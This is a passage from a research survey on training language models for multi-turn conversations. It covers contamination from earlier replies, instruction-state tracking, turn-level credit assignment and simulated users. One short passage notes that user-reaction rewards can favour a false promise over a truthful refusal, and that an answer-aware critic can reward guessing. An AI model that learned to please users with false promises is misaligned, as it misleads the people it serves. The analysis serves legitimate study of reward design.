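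*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tested this more directly by editing the transcript. It took finished conversations from the sharded benchmark, kept the user's messages, replaced every model reply before the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model generate the last reply again. Across 2,973 conversations and five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577. This gain of 0.027 closes roughly a seventh of the gap between complete prompts and sharded conversations, which ranged from 0.137 to 0.224 depending on the model.

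This average combines large gains and losses. Scores rose by 0.223 on Actions, where the model writes commands for other software, and fell by 0.133 on Code, perhaps because earlier drafts of a program contain useful work. DeepSeek V3.2's scores fell by 0.149 on average, while the other four models' scores rose.

The researchers then took 237 conversations in which the model had done clearly worse than with the complete prompt, neutralised one reply at a time, and had the model regenerate everything after it. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one of these changes improved the final score. But 57.6% of the individual changes left the score as it was, while 31.5% raised it and 10.8% lowered it. The harmful replies were not consistently early or late in the conversation.

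Earlier replies can contribute to many failures even though deleting them barely raises the average, because they also contribute to successes. On the four tasks with right-or-wrong answers, 595 of the 1,924 conversations had originally failed. Neutralising all earlier replies turned 303 of these failures (50.9%) into successes, but it also turned 195 of the 1,329 successes (14.7%) into failures. The net gain was 108 conversations, less than 6% of the total.

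The samples also differ. Chen and colleagues studied only failures on problems that the model could usually solve, which excludes many errors unrelated to the conversation. Their figure of 70% to 90% may be about right for those failures, but removing earlier replies would not necessarily recover that share of the lost accuracy.

The 63.7% probably overstates the harm that individual replies do. Each selected conversation had about six replies to test, so there were several chances for a new version to succeed by luck. When Li and colleagues repeated 60 of the edits with the largest effects, only 72% gave the same kind of result in all three runs. As a control, they regenerated 40 Qwen3-14B conversations with and without the edits. The edits still raised scores by 0.085 on average, so luck doesn't explain the whole effect.

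Shortening the conversation doesn't explain the improvement either. In 264 conversations, replacing the earlier replies with neutral text of similar length raised scores by 0.068, compared with 0.069 for the short replacement. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) extends the finding to questions about videos. Deleting earlier replies improved all six models tested, by 2.4 to 12.1 points, but again accounted for only part of the gap between multi-turn and single-prompt scores.

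Real conversations depend less on the full record than sharded ones do. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) estimate that 36.4% of user messages in the middle of real chats make sense by themselves. When they replaced each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary, GPT-5 as judge often rated the model's next reply at least as highly as one written with the full history. Deleting all the history made replies much worse.

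They also looked for replies that an earlier reply had contaminated. In one conversation, a user had code that plotted data with UMAP and asked to use t-SNE instead. The model carried over a setting that suited only UMAP, which introduced a bug. By an automatic count, such contamination affected 14.3% of GPT-5.2's replies, and most often the model kept to an earlier plan despite a new instruction. In the three most common categories, replacing the earlier replies with unrelated text of equal length eliminated every case. This rules out length as the cause, but the replacement also removed the mistakes the model could have copied, so we can infer little from the result about how well the new replies served the user.

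Edited histories can also supply training targets. *MAIGO* (2026) has the model hold a sharded conversation, then trains it towards what it would have written if its earlier replies had been removed from the history. Unlike RLSTA, it trains the intermediate replies as well as the last one. A model that learns this way to avoid the first bad assumption has less to revise later.

### A short note in place of the history

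A more radical option is to keep no transcript at all. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, train a model to carry a note of at most 256 tokens from turn to turn. At turn $t$ the model reads the question $q$, its current note $m_t$ and the new shard $s_t$, and writes a replacement:

$$m_{t+1} \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q, m_t, s_t).$$

After the last shard, the model answers from the question and the note alone. For Jay's problem, the note might grow from "20 an hour" to "20 an hour, wants 60" and finally include the two that melt every 15 minutes. The model can't copy the answer "3 hours" from an earlier reply unless it wrote that answer in the note.

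The model produces four complete sequences of notes for each problem, and training makes those that lead to a correct answer more likely, without specifying what a good note contains. Trained only on GSM8K, Qwen3-4B improved from 37.0% to 87.7% on sharded GSM8K problems and from 26.0% to 63.8% on the harder MATH500. The low starting scores are partly due to a limit on reply length. With half that limit, the untrained model scored 5.0% on MATH500.

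A model trained with notes scored 15.2 to 35.6 percentage points higher than one trained on the same shards with the full history, even when both were given the full history during the test. The advantage therefore can't come only from a shorter input. Luo and colleagues suggest that a model learns to combine information more reliably when it has to compress it.

Adding irrelevant text to the training made the notes more selective. With four unrelated passages between successive shards, the standard version scored 43.8% on MATH500, and a version trained with such passages scored 57.0%. Both versions also improved on questions about long documents, which were not part of the training.

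This set-up removes much of what makes sharded conversations hard. It repeats the question at every turn, so the model can't forget it, and doesn't ask for an answer before the last shard. The results therefore show that the model can combine fragments, but not whether it would withhold or retract a premature answer in an ordinary chat. The shards also never correct each other, so the model gets no practice deleting a fact from its note. The experiments cover only two Qwen models.

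### Rules that change during the conversation

Users also change instructions about the reply itself. Someone may ask for a summary in bullet points, add a limit of 100 words, and then withdraw the request for bullet points. *StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) measures forgetting and inertia separately. *Persistence* is the share of current rules that a reply follows, and *relapse* is the share of withdrawn rules that it still follows. A program checks each rule. Relapse counts only rules that a reply would rarely satisfy by chance. For example, if a model seldom uses commas, a reply without them isn't evidence that the model is still following a withdrawn ban on commas.

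Llama-3.1-8B followed 79% of current rules and still followed 11% of withdrawn ones. Telling it to write down the current rules before each reply made both figures worse, because its lists were fully correct only 0.3% of the time. Varshney and Yadav therefore trained it to keep a list of both current and withdrawn rules. They generated the conversations with a script, so they knew the correct list at every turn. They trained the model first on examples and then on its own output, keeping only the turns where the list was exactly right and the reply obeyed it.

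After this training, the model wrote the correct list in 92% of turns on conversations like those in training, but it followed withdrawn rules about twice as often as before. Forgetting can't be the cause, because the model could record that the user had dropped the bullet points and then write bullet points anyway. It had learned from the examples to obey rules more strictly, and the filter removed replies that followed withdrawn rules but did not penalise them.

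The last stage supplies that penalty by applying DPO to 931 pairs of the model's own replies. In most pairs, the rejected reply follows a withdrawn rule and the preferred one doesn't. The table shows the results, as percentages, on new conversations, some with kinds of rules absent from training, and on two public benchmarks.

| Measure | Original model | After learning from examples | After the DPO stage | Average of original and final weights |
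|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with no error of either kind | 29.0 | 32.7 | 37.0 | 41.3 |
| Withdrawn rules still followed | 13.0 | 24.6 | 9.4 | 15.2 |
| Current rules followed | 79.9 | 85.3 | 83.4 | 88.5 |
| IFEval (single prompts) | 72.5 | 66.7 | 66.0 | 70.6 |
| Multi-IF, third turn | 40.0 | 35.1 | 33.6 | 40.7 |

The effect depended on the type of pair. Pairs that contrasted only obeying and breaking current rules raised relapse to 28.4%, and randomly swapping half the labels removed the benefit. A second Llama run reduced relapse by a smaller amount relative to the original model, and the confidence interval for the reduction included zero. On Qwen2.5-7B, relapse fell from 23.0% to 14.4%.

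The final model lost about 6.5 points on IFEval, which tests single prompts, and on the third turn of Multi-IF, where rules accumulate and never change. Most of this loss came before the DPO stage, so training on a narrow set of formatting rules is a likelier cause than the penalty for relapse. Averaging the original and final weights nearly restored the benchmark scores, but relapse rose to slightly above its original level. A developer who wants the low relapse rate would have to accept the loss or mix in more general training data, which Varshney and Yadav suggest but did not test.

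Reminding a model which rules have been withdrawn can make it follow more of them. In one comparison, the untrained model followed 14.8% of the withdrawn rules when a program added an accurate list of the current rules to each request. It followed 38.0% when the list also included the withdrawn rules under a heading with an instruction not to follow them. However, *Dead text or binding clause?* found that even a one-sentence note about a withdrawal helped in its programming conversations.

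A list of current and withdrawn rules doesn't cover every change. For example, a user who says "Skip the table this once" is suspending a rule for one reply, and the model should follow it again afterward. StateIF, the method in *When Instructions Change* (Yang, 2026), assigns each instruction one of six states and trains models to track those states.

| State | Example |
|---|---|
| Active | "No more than 80 euros" |
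| Superseded | "Friday", after "Saturday instead" |
| Revoked | "A window seat", after "The seat doesn't matter" |
| Expired | "Just this once, answer in French", after that answer |
| Dormant | "If the direct train is full, go via Dijon", while it has seats |
| Conflict | "Show me your internal prices", when the developer's instructions forbid it |

Instructions move between these states through seven kinds of action: adding, overriding, revoking, making an exception, setting a condition, reaffirming and expiring. The developer's instruction stays active when the traveller's conflicts with it. If two of her own demands conflict, a later override replaces the earlier one, but impossible combinations of demands are a separate type in Yang's training dialogues.

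Three language models generate the training data. One plays the user, one updates the states and checks them, and one answers. A second model then learns to begin its private reasoning with the current state of every instruction. Finally, GRPO rewards both the answer and this list. With equal weights, the answer earns

$$R_{\text{out}} = \frac{\text{active instructions followed}}{\text{all active instructions}} - \lambda\,\frac{\text{lapsed instructions still followed}}{\text{all lapsed instructions}}.$$

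A reply that follows three of four active instructions and one of two lapsed ones receives a reward of $0.75 - 0.5\lambda$. The penalty for following a lapsed instruction doesn't apply when doing so is no evidence that the model ignored the update. For example, if a 500-word limit is raised to 800, a 400-word reply satisfies both limits and loses no reward. Separate terms reward an accurate list of states and penalise repetitive reasoning and invented instructions.

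StateIF raised average scores across nine measures on five public benchmarks by 6.4 points for Qwen3-4B, 10.3 for the 8B model and 12.7 for the 32B model. Unlike StateWise, it also improved scores on single-prompt tests. The clearest gains came in long conversations. On SEQUOR, a benchmark where users add and replace instructions, the share of turns in which the 32B model met every requirement fell by 32.5 points over 30 turns before training, but by only 3.0 points after it.

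These comparisons are with the original models, so they don't show how much of the gain came from tracking states and how much from the 12,900 selected examples of good replies. The benchmark scores also don't separately measure how often a model follows a withdrawn instruction, the error that the penalty targets. StateIF scored 50.9% on MultiChallenge, whose tasks involve remembering instructions and editing earlier versions but not withdrawing a constraint. ImpRIF, which trains the same 32B model on complex single requests, scored 57.8%.

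## Assigning credit across the turns of a conversation

RLSTA avoids the problem of credit assignment by training only the last reply. Methods that train on whole conversations have to solve it.

Suppose the traveller again asks for a Friday train from Lyon to Paris. The model asks when she must arrive, and she says by eleven. It offers her two trains, and she picks the one for 60 euros. The model then books the other one, for 95 euros. The ticket exceeds her budget, so the conversation scores 0. GRPO compares it with three other conversations that began with the same message, two of which succeeded. The four rewards have a mean and a standard deviation of 0.5, so every token in the failed conversation gets an advantage of $-1$, including those in the model's question about her arrival time.

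Now suppose we knew the current model's chance of success from each point in the conversation. A reply's credit would then be the change it makes to that chance, again divided by 0.5.

| Reply | Chance of success before | After | Conversation-level advantage | Turn-level advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks when she must arrive | 50% | 80% | −1 | +0.6 |
| Offers two trains | 80% | 90% | −1 | +0.2 |
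| Books the wrong one | 90% | 0% | −1 | −1.8 |

With conversation-level credit, the update makes the question, the offer and the booking all less likely. Turn-level credit makes only the booking less likely and the other two replies more likely.

Conversation-level credit is correct on average. Four in five conversations with the arrival question succeed, so if the group's average stays near 0.5, the question gets $+1$ four times for every $-1$, which averages to $+0.6$, as in the last column. But the standard deviation is 0.8, so a question that appears in only a few conversations can easily get too little credit by chance. Simulated conversations take a lot of compute, which limits how many a developer can average over.

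*RTPO* (2026) analyses what a conversation's advantage contains. In this report's notation, for the reply $y_k$ after history $h_k$,

$$R - \mathbb{E}[R] = \big(V(h_k) - \mathbb{E}[R]\big) + \big(Q(h_k,y_k) - V(h_k)\big) + \big(R - Q(h_k,y_k)\big).$$

The first term measures how well the conversation was already going, the middle term is the reply's own credit, and the last term covers luck and later replies. For the arrival question, the sum is $-0.5 = 0 + 0.3 - 0.8$, so the later mistake ($-0.8$) outweighs the question's credit ($0.3$). *TRACE* (2026) describes the same problem in tool use, where a final score cannot separate useful calls from redundant or harmful ones in the same run.

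### Comparing whole conversations

Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, collect preferences between complete conversations. Like Zhang and colleagues, they think raters can't judge a clarifying question well without seeing what follows it.

Their algorithm, MTPO, looks for a policy whose conversations no other policy's conversations beat more than half the time. It improves the policy by playing it against itself. After round $t$, the new policy is

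$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid h) \ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid h)^{\alpha\eta_t}\; \pi_t(y \mid h)^{1-\alpha\eta_t}\; e^{\eta_t Q_t(h,y)}.$$

Here $Q_t(h,y)$ is the probability that a conversation continuing from reply $y$ is preferred to a new conversation by the same policy, minus a penalty, weighted by $\alpha$, for drifting from the reference model. The step size is $\eta_t$. The new conversation starts from the opening message, so each reply is compared with quite different ways of handling the request. $Q_t$ gives credit to each reply even though the preferences cover only whole conversations.

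The paper proves that MTPO converges to the best policy $\pi^*$ in the penalised game:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_t) \ \le\ \frac{32\,H\,B^2}{\alpha^2 (t+1)},$$

where $H$ is the number of turns and $B$ limits the size of $Q_t$. The theorem assumes a *tabular* policy, which stores a separate probability for every reply to every possible history. It also takes $Q_t$ as exactly known and the preference model as fixed. The guarantee is loose, too. With ten turns, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $B = 1$, the bound drops below 1 only after about 32,000 rounds.

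The theorem doesn't cover the version that Shani and colleagues trained, because a language model shares its weights across all histories and has to estimate $Q_t$. That version learns the values with a second network and drops the term that keeps each policy close to the previous one.

In one test of MTPO, a language model teaches a simulated student without knowing in advance how the student likes to learn. Gemini Ultra supplied the training preferences and also judged the results. When the teacher was a 3-billion-parameter model, Gemini Ultra preferred a variant of MTPO to single-turn RLHF in 95% of comparisons and to RLHF with a reward for the whole conversation in 86%. With a 770-million-parameter model, the figures were 72% and 71%. The judge's instructions favour clear, enthusiastic teaching that encourages questions, so a higher preference rate doesn't show that the teacher found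 out how the student wanted to learn.

### Branching from the same history

Gao and colleagues call their method REFUEL. The current policy talks to a simulated user, and the algorithm picks a random turn. It then returns to that point, has the policy write a second reply, and lets both conversations run to the end. If $\tau$ follows from reply $y$ and $\tau'$ from reply $y'$, the new policy minimises the average of

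$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid h)}{\pi_t(y\mid h)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y'\mid h)}{\pi_t(y'\mid h)}\right] - \big[R(\tau)-R(\tau')\big]\right)^2.$$

The conversations share a history, so the difference in their scores is an unbiased but noisy estimate of the difference in the two replies' expected scores. Suppose the branch comes after the traveller has picked the cheaper train. One reply books that train and scores 1, and the other books the more expensive one and scores 0. If the policy fits this pair exactly with $\eta = 1$, the odds of the correct booking relative to the wrong one rise by a factor of $e$, about 2.7. This comparison can't penalise the arrival question, which is in the shared history, so the algorithm has to branch at the first turn to evaluate it.

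The method needs no separate network for values. Its performance guarantee is

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_t) \ \le\ O\!\left(H\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{T}} + H\sqrt{C_s C_y\,\epsilon}\right)$$

for at least one of the $T$ policies that training produces. Here $J$ is the expected reward and $\epsilon$ is the average squared error of the fit. $C_s$ and $C_y$ measure how much likelier the comparison policy $\pi^*$ is to reach any given history, or send any given reply, than the policies in training. If the model in training never asks about arrival times, $C_y$ is infinite for a policy that does, and the theorem promises nothing about catching up with it.

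Gao and colleagues trained four versions of Llama-3-8B on reasoning tasks from the UltraInteract dataset. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each version to the original model. All four use the same kind of regression but differ in which turns they train on and whose histories they use.

| Training | Turn 1 | Turn 3 | Turn 5 | Average of five turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last turn, stored histories | 60.0 | 51.6 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
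| Last turn, the model's own histories | 55.2 | 54.2 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| Any turn, stored histories | 58.3 | 53.8 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| Any turn, own histories (REFUEL) | 55.2 | 58.8 | 58.6 | 56.6 |

Using the model's own histories added about 2.7 points, as did looking ahead from any turn, and doing both added 5.1. With 500 test prompts, each per-turn figure has a standard error of roughly two points, so the overall pattern is better evidence than any single gap. The trained model beat Llama-3.1-70B at the fourth and fifth turns, which supports the paper's claim that it does better in long dialogues, but the larger model did better at the first three turns and on average.

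### Learning a value for each reply

Branching requires fresh conversations for every comparison. Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024), in *ArCHer*, instead train a *critic*, a model that predicts the final result from any point. It learns from two targets:

$$Q(h_k,y_k) \leftarrow r_k + \gamma V(h_{k+1}), \qquad V(h) \leftarrow \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[Q(h,y)\big].$$

Training moves the estimated value of a reply towards its immediate reward plus the predicted value of the history that follows. In the traveller's conversation, the target for the arrival question is the 80% chance of success after her answer. The careless booking two turns later has its own target of 0 and doesn't directly change the target for the question.

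The critic treats a whole reply as one action, so if each of the three replies has 200 tokens, it passes the final result back over three steps instead of 600. A second algorithm trains the policy token by token, with the reply's advantage $Q - V$ as its reward. Because the critic can learn from old conversations, ArCHer needed about a hundredth as much interaction as methods such as PPO, which discard their data after each update, but it requires training two more language models, one for $Q$ and one for $V$. The tests used models of up to 7 billion parameters on text games and a simulated shopping site.

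Success is hard for the critic to predict without information about what the user wants. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives the critic the reference solution, $c$, which the policy never receives. Its benchmark, ColBench, includes programming tasks in which the model gets a brief description of a function and has up to ten rounds to obtain the missing details. A simulated user with access to the reference solution answers the model's questions. The model succeeds only if its function passes ten hidden tests.

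The critic is itself a language model, and its score for a reply of $L$ tokens is

$$A_\theta(h,y,c) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^l \mid h, y^{<l}, c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^l \mid h, y^{<l}, c)}.$$

Training takes two conversations about the same task, one better ($+$) and one worse ($-$), and minimises

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_k A_\theta(h_k^+,y_k^+,c) - \beta\sum_k A_\theta(h_k^-,y_k^-,c)\Big),$$

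where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. No one labels individual turns. A useful type of question tends to appear in better conversations, so over many pairs its score rises even if some of those conversations later go wrong. In the second stage, the policy writes 16 candidate replies to each stored history, the critic ranks them, and DPO favours replies from the top half.

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | Programming tasks solved |
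|---|---|
| None added | 22.4% |
| Imitating successful conversations | 28.2% |
| DPO on whole conversations | 34.4% |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4% |
| SWEET-RL without the reference solution | 31.2% |
| SWEET-RL without dividing by reply length | 3.6% |

GPT-4o also solved 40.4%. When the critic lacked the reference solution, SWEET-RL scored three points lower than plain DPO on whole conversations. SWEET-RL also did worse than plain DPO when it had only 3,000 training examples, because the critic needs more data to produce reliable rankings.

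A critic with access to the answer can also wrongly favour guessing when guesses often succeed. In the earlier example, the traveller means Friday the 18th with probability 0.6. When that is her date, a critic given the answer values booking the 18th at 0.9 and asking at 0.8, so it ranks the booking first. When she means the 11th, it ranks the question first. The booking therefore ranks first 60% of the time, although its average value is only 0.54, against 0.80 for the question. DPO uses only the order of the replies, so it could train the model to guess. ColBench leaves out so many details that a lucky guess is unlikely, which may hide this weakness.

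### Taking credit from the user's next message

Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, assign credit using evidence already in the conversation, such as the user's replies. If the traveller answers "By eleven", the question probably worked, but if she writes "No, that's the expensive one", the booking was probably wrong.

Their method is called Feedback-Aware Credit Assignment, or FACA. The simulated user labels each of its messages privately. Confirming, closing the conversation or supplying requested information counts as $+1$. Asking for clarification, challenging a solution or changing its mind counts as $-1$, and vague messages count as 0. The label applies to everything the agent did since the user's previous message, including calls to software. FACA compares the labels at turn $k$ across the group, which gives a reaction advantage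 $A^{\text{react}}_{i,k}$, and adds it to the usual GRPO advantage:

$$A_{i,k} = A^{\text{outcome}}_i + \lambda A^{\text{react}}_{i,k}, \qquad \lambda = 0.5.$$

Suppose the group contains the careless conversation and three others. One follows the same course but books the right train. Another asks about time and budget together, then books correctly. The last immediately books an afternoon train and, when the traveller objects, switches her to the 95-euro one, which she also rejects. The first replies get labels of $+1$, $+1$, $+1$ and $-1$, so each opening question has a reaction advantage of $+0.58$. In the careless conversation, the question's total is $-1 + 0.29 = -0.71$. The offer also gets $-0.71$, and the wrong booking gets $-1.5$. FACA thus penalizes the booking most but still makes the question less likely. If all four conversations had failed, the outcome advantage would be zero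 and the question would get $+0.29$.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models on airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service problems, and tested them on nine domains from three versions of the benchmark. Training with ordinary GRPO used the same simulator and starting model.

| Share of tasks solved | 8B, GRPO | 8B, FACA | 14B, GRPO | 14B, FACA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
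| All nine domains | 34.7% | 40.6% | 42.5% | 52.7% |
| Telecom, second version | 30.7% | 41.2% | 26.3% | 83.6% |
| Telecom, third version | 29.8% | 53.5% | 50.6% | 82.7% |

The scores are averages over three training runs. Most of the gain comes from telecom, where the user operates the phone and reports what happened. Over the other seven domains, the average gain was 2.7 points for the smaller model and 0.4 for the larger.

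A single-run comparison on the smaller model suggests that the labels carry information. Average scores were 39.4% with correct labels, 32.7% with random labels and 33.9% with each label shifted by one turn. Training on outcomes alone gave 34.7%, slightly better than training with random or shifted labels.

In the telecom transcripts, better recovery from tool-use errors may explain more of FACA's gain than better questions do. On the second version, one 14B FACA model solved 73 tasks that its GRPO counterpart failed. In 68 of them, the GRPO model had used up its allowance of errors. In the conversation that Zhao and colleagues examine closely, both models tried to operate tools that only the user could use, but the FACA model recovered and handed control back to the user.

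### Turn rewards against conversation rewards

*UserRL* (Qian, Liu et al., 2025) compared several ways of distributing rewards in eight environments, including travel planning, persuasion and guessing games. Each environment gives points during the conversation, for example when the model uncovers a preference.

Training collapsed when each turn received only the reward it earned directly. A useful question in a guessing game earns no direct reward, so UserRL's formula gives it an advantage of zero minus the average score of whole conversations. That advantage is negative whenever the average is positive.

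The best method gave every turn equal credit and scored the conversation by

$$R(\tau) = \sum_k \gamma^{k-1} r_k,$$

so that early progress counted for more. Qwen3-8B averaged 0.565 with this score, against 0.508 with a plain sum. Crediting each turn with the discounted points that came after it gave 0.554, and rescaling each turn's own points gave 0.534. Qian and colleagues conclude that scoring the conversation well matters more than distinguishing turns. Their turn scores were simple formulas, however, and they say themselves that these can't tell an insightful question from an irrelevant one.

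A method from 2026 tries to make that distinction. Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoPO*, credit a reply by how much the user's response to it changes what the model does next:

$$r_k^{\text{info}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big[\log\pi_\theta(y_{k+1}^l \mid h_k, y_k, x_{k+1}, y_{k+1}^{<l}) - \log\pi_\theta(y_{k+1}^l \mid h_k, y_k, \varnothing, y_{k+1}^{<l})\Big].$$

The second term replaces the user's message $x_{k+1}$ with "No information found." Unlike CIGAsk's information gain, this score doesn't require the correct answer. But it also doesn't distinguish useful changes from useless ones. If the traveller wants a window seat and the model then books one, the seat question earns credit even if the train arrives too late.

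InfoPO therefore adds the information score to the outcome advantage and gives that score less weight when outcomes within the group differ. The information score does not appear to be enough on its own. Without the outcome reward, the average score across three benchmarks fell from 0.455 to 0.312 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.481 to 0.319 for Qwen3-4B, slightly below the untrained Qwen3-4B's 0.326.

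The 7B model solved 42.6% of ColBench's programming tasks when trained with InfoPO and 32.7% when trained with UserRL's method. But for every model, Kong and colleagues skipped a stage that Qian and colleagues found critical, in which the model first learns to imitate examples. UserRL's own 4B model, which went through that stage, scored higher than InfoPO's 4B model in five of the eight environments. This weakens the claim that turn-level credit explains InfoPO's lead, though it doesn't settle which method is better, because the two papers used different simulated users for testing.

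The newest scores on these environments come from Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, published in October. Their coaching model reads the simulated user's private thoughts and next message, then writes a note on how the agent's reply could have been better. A copy of the agent rereads the reply with the note in view. Training then strengthens the tokens in the reply according to the weight

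$$w = \text{sigmoid}\big(\beta\,[\log\pi(\text{token}\mid h,\text{note}) - \log\pi(\text{token}\mid h)]\big).$$

Tokens that look better given the note get more weight. The weight is never negative, so the coaching term can't make a bad reply less likely, and that is left to GRPO. Averaged over nine unfamiliar simulated users, GRPO scored 29.5 and GRPO with coaching scored 31.1. Coaching raised the score with all nine, by 0.2 to 2.6 points. Replacing GPT-5.5 as the simulated user during training had already raised GRPO's average from 26.1 to 29.5, about twice the gain from coaching.

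Some methods that use the term "turn-level" still spread the reward over the whole conversation. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Just Ask*, train a model to find an object in a video when the description fits several. With a reward only for the final answer, their model either stopped asking too early or repeated itself. They added a reward for narrowing down the candidates:

$$\frac{\log N_0 - \log N_K}{\log N_0} + \frac{\text{questions that removed a candidate}}{\text{all questions}}.$$

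If two questions cut eight candidates to four and then to two, the score is $2/3 + 1 \approx 1.67$. A repeated third question lowers it to $2/3 + 2/3 \approx 1.33$. The algorithm adds this score to the conversation's total before comparing conversations, so the repeated question gets no more blame than the useful ones. A separate adjustment then changes the size of each token's update but not its direction.

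### Where finer credit fails

Inaccurate turn scores can harm training. SWEET-RL without the reference solution and FACA with displaced labels both did worse than methods that did not distinguish between turns. Conversation-level credit is noisy, but its errors tend to average out, whereas a critic that wrongly gives low scores to a type of question will penalise it every time.

Some turn scores reward replies for seeming helpful. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues had a language model choose between candidate replies and found that length and formatting easily distracted it, even though it could see the reference solution. Under FACA, the agent can lose credit for truthfully telling the traveller that no train meets both her conditions, because she may challenge the reply. A false promise may earn her approval, and only the final check of the booking counts against it.

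Kong and colleagues looked for one form of this in InfoPO. In the 10% of turns with the highest information scores, 59% were questions about specific missing details and 12% were generic open questions. InfoPO gives the information score less weight as outcomes diverge. When they removed this adjustment, generic questions became much more common and conversations grew longer.

Credit is hardest to assign in long conversations that rarely succeed. If a model succeeds in 2% of conversations, a group of five contains a success less than 10% of the time. In the other groups, GRPO's outcome advantages are all zero. REFUEL has the same problem, because two failed branches give a difference of zero. Early in the 7B model's training with InfoPO, outcomes were identical in 76% of groups on the second version of τ-bench, where conversations can last 50 turns, compared with 31% on ColBench.

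In these groups, the turn score is the only training signal, and InfoPO gives it the most weight there. Training can continue, but there are no successes to show whether the questions help. InfoPO's final success rates on that benchmark were only 16% to 19%, depending on the domain. A more reliable remedy may be to make some successes likely first, as UserRL does with imitation and RLAAR does by starting with short conversations.

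### Better early moves or better final answers

A higher score at the end of a conversation doesn't prove strategic coherence, because a model that asks the same questions as before but writes better code will also solve more tasks. Tests on underspecified requests are more informative because the model has to obtain missing information before it can succeed.

| Method | What the tests asked of the model | Evidence of better early moves |
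|---|---|---|
| MTPO | Teach a student with an unstated learning style; sell a car | Indirect: a judge preferred the whole conversation |
| REFUEL | Complete reasoning tasks with follow-up messages | Weak: replies improved mainly from the third turn |
| ArCHer | Text games and online shopping | Indirect: higher final scores where information has to be gathered |
| SWEET-RL | Underspecified programs and web pages | Moderate: success depends on hidden details |
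| FACA | Customer service in which users reveal details gradually | Weak: gains come mostly from telecom |
| InfoPO | Underspecified programs, travel and other user goals | Strongest: informative questions moved to the first turns |

When InfoPO was trained on UserRL's environments and ColBench, conversations at first grew longer while individual replies grew shorter. The turns that most changed the model's next action increasingly clustered at the start of the conversation. Under UserRL's method, both conversations and replies shrank from the start of training. Because InfoPO directly rewards informative turns, an increase in their number alone would prove little. But the reward does not explicitly favor early turns, and task success also rose.

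SWEET-RL's evidence is less direct. On the programming tasks, the untrained model solved 6.9% when it had to answer immediately and 22.4% when it could talk to the user first, so obtaining details matters. Training might have improved the questions, the final code or both. One test would be to have the trained model conduct each conversation up to the last turn and the untrained model write the program. If the untrained model then solved more than the 22.4% it solved after asking its own questions, training must have improved the questions.

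## How far simulated users can be trusted

Most multi-turn methods learn from conversations in which a language model plays the user, because training needs more conversations than people can supply. GRPO compares several conversations that start from the same request, and in each one the user must respond to what the current policy writes. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, train small booking agents for 120 steps, with eight tasks per step and eight conversations per task. One run takes 7,680 conversations, so comparing five reward designs would take nearly 40,000.

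Training with a simulator replaces the real users' message distribution, $P_U$, in the multi-turn objective with the simulator's distribution, $P_S$. The trained policy will serve real users well only if $P_S$ resembles $P_U$ in the conversations the policy leads to.

A simulator's instructions usually contain the whole request, so the simulated user can answer almost any question about it. Simulated users also tend to reveal the request early. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) found that real users conveyed 56% of their task in the first message, whereas two leading models playing users conveyed 70% to 77%. Simulated users also seldom give up. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4o, playing the user, to end each conversation once the user's aim was met. Its F1 score for stopping where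 real users had stopped was 1.4 out of 100.

### Why questions look cheap in training

Rearranged, the break-even rule for questions makes asking worthwhile when

$$p < 1 - \frac{c}{s\,q}.$$

Suppose the model succeeds 90% of the time once it knows which reading is intended ($s = 0.9$), the simulator always answers ($q = 1$), and the reward deducts 0.02 for the extra text ($c = 0.02$). The policy then learns to ask whenever the likelier reading's probability $p$ is below about 0.98. If real travellers answer usefully half the time ($q = 0.5$) and the inconvenience of a question is equivalent to a 0.1 deduction ($c = 0.1$), the policy should ask only when $p$ is below about 0.78.

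At $p = 0.9$, asking gains 0.07 in the simulation but loses 0.055 in use. If travellers who don't answer usefully also leave, asking yields 0.35, compared with 0.81 for booking the likelier date at once.

Bao and colleagues kept the simulator the same but replaced each sentence of its replies with "[inaudible]" with a probability of 20% or 40%. The simulated user didn't know what the agent had missed. A Qwen3.5-4B agent trained on intact replies solved 53.9% of the retail tasks in τ²-bench when replies were intact, but 41.2% at the 40% setting. Training at the 40% setting didn't help, as the resulting agent solved 39.2%.

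Asking more often didn't help when replies were masked, meaning that some of their text was removed. On ToolWOZ, a set of booking tasks, a prompt warning that replies might be incomplete made agents ask five times as often after a masked reply. Success rose by 1.9 points for the untrained agent and fell by 1.2 points for the trained one. The researchers then replayed 150 conversations from points where masking seemed to have removed a needed detail. Restoring the lost text raised success by 11 points. Asking once for it to be repeated recovered 41% of that gain, while asking after every masked reply recovered 12%. Among the 105 cases that passed a later check, the single request recovered 25%.

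Training on masked replies helped more when Bao and colleagues also changed the credit assignment. Their method has the agent record what it knows and what is missing, then compares turns from different conversations that reached the same situation. At the 40% setting, this raised the 4B agent's success on ToolWOZ from 74.8% to 81.5%. However, each figure comes from one training run, and repeated runs of one configuration differed by up to 6.1 points. The visible marker also makes the problem easier than it is in practice, because a user who forgets to mention her budget leaves no marker in the text.

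### Policies that learn the simulator

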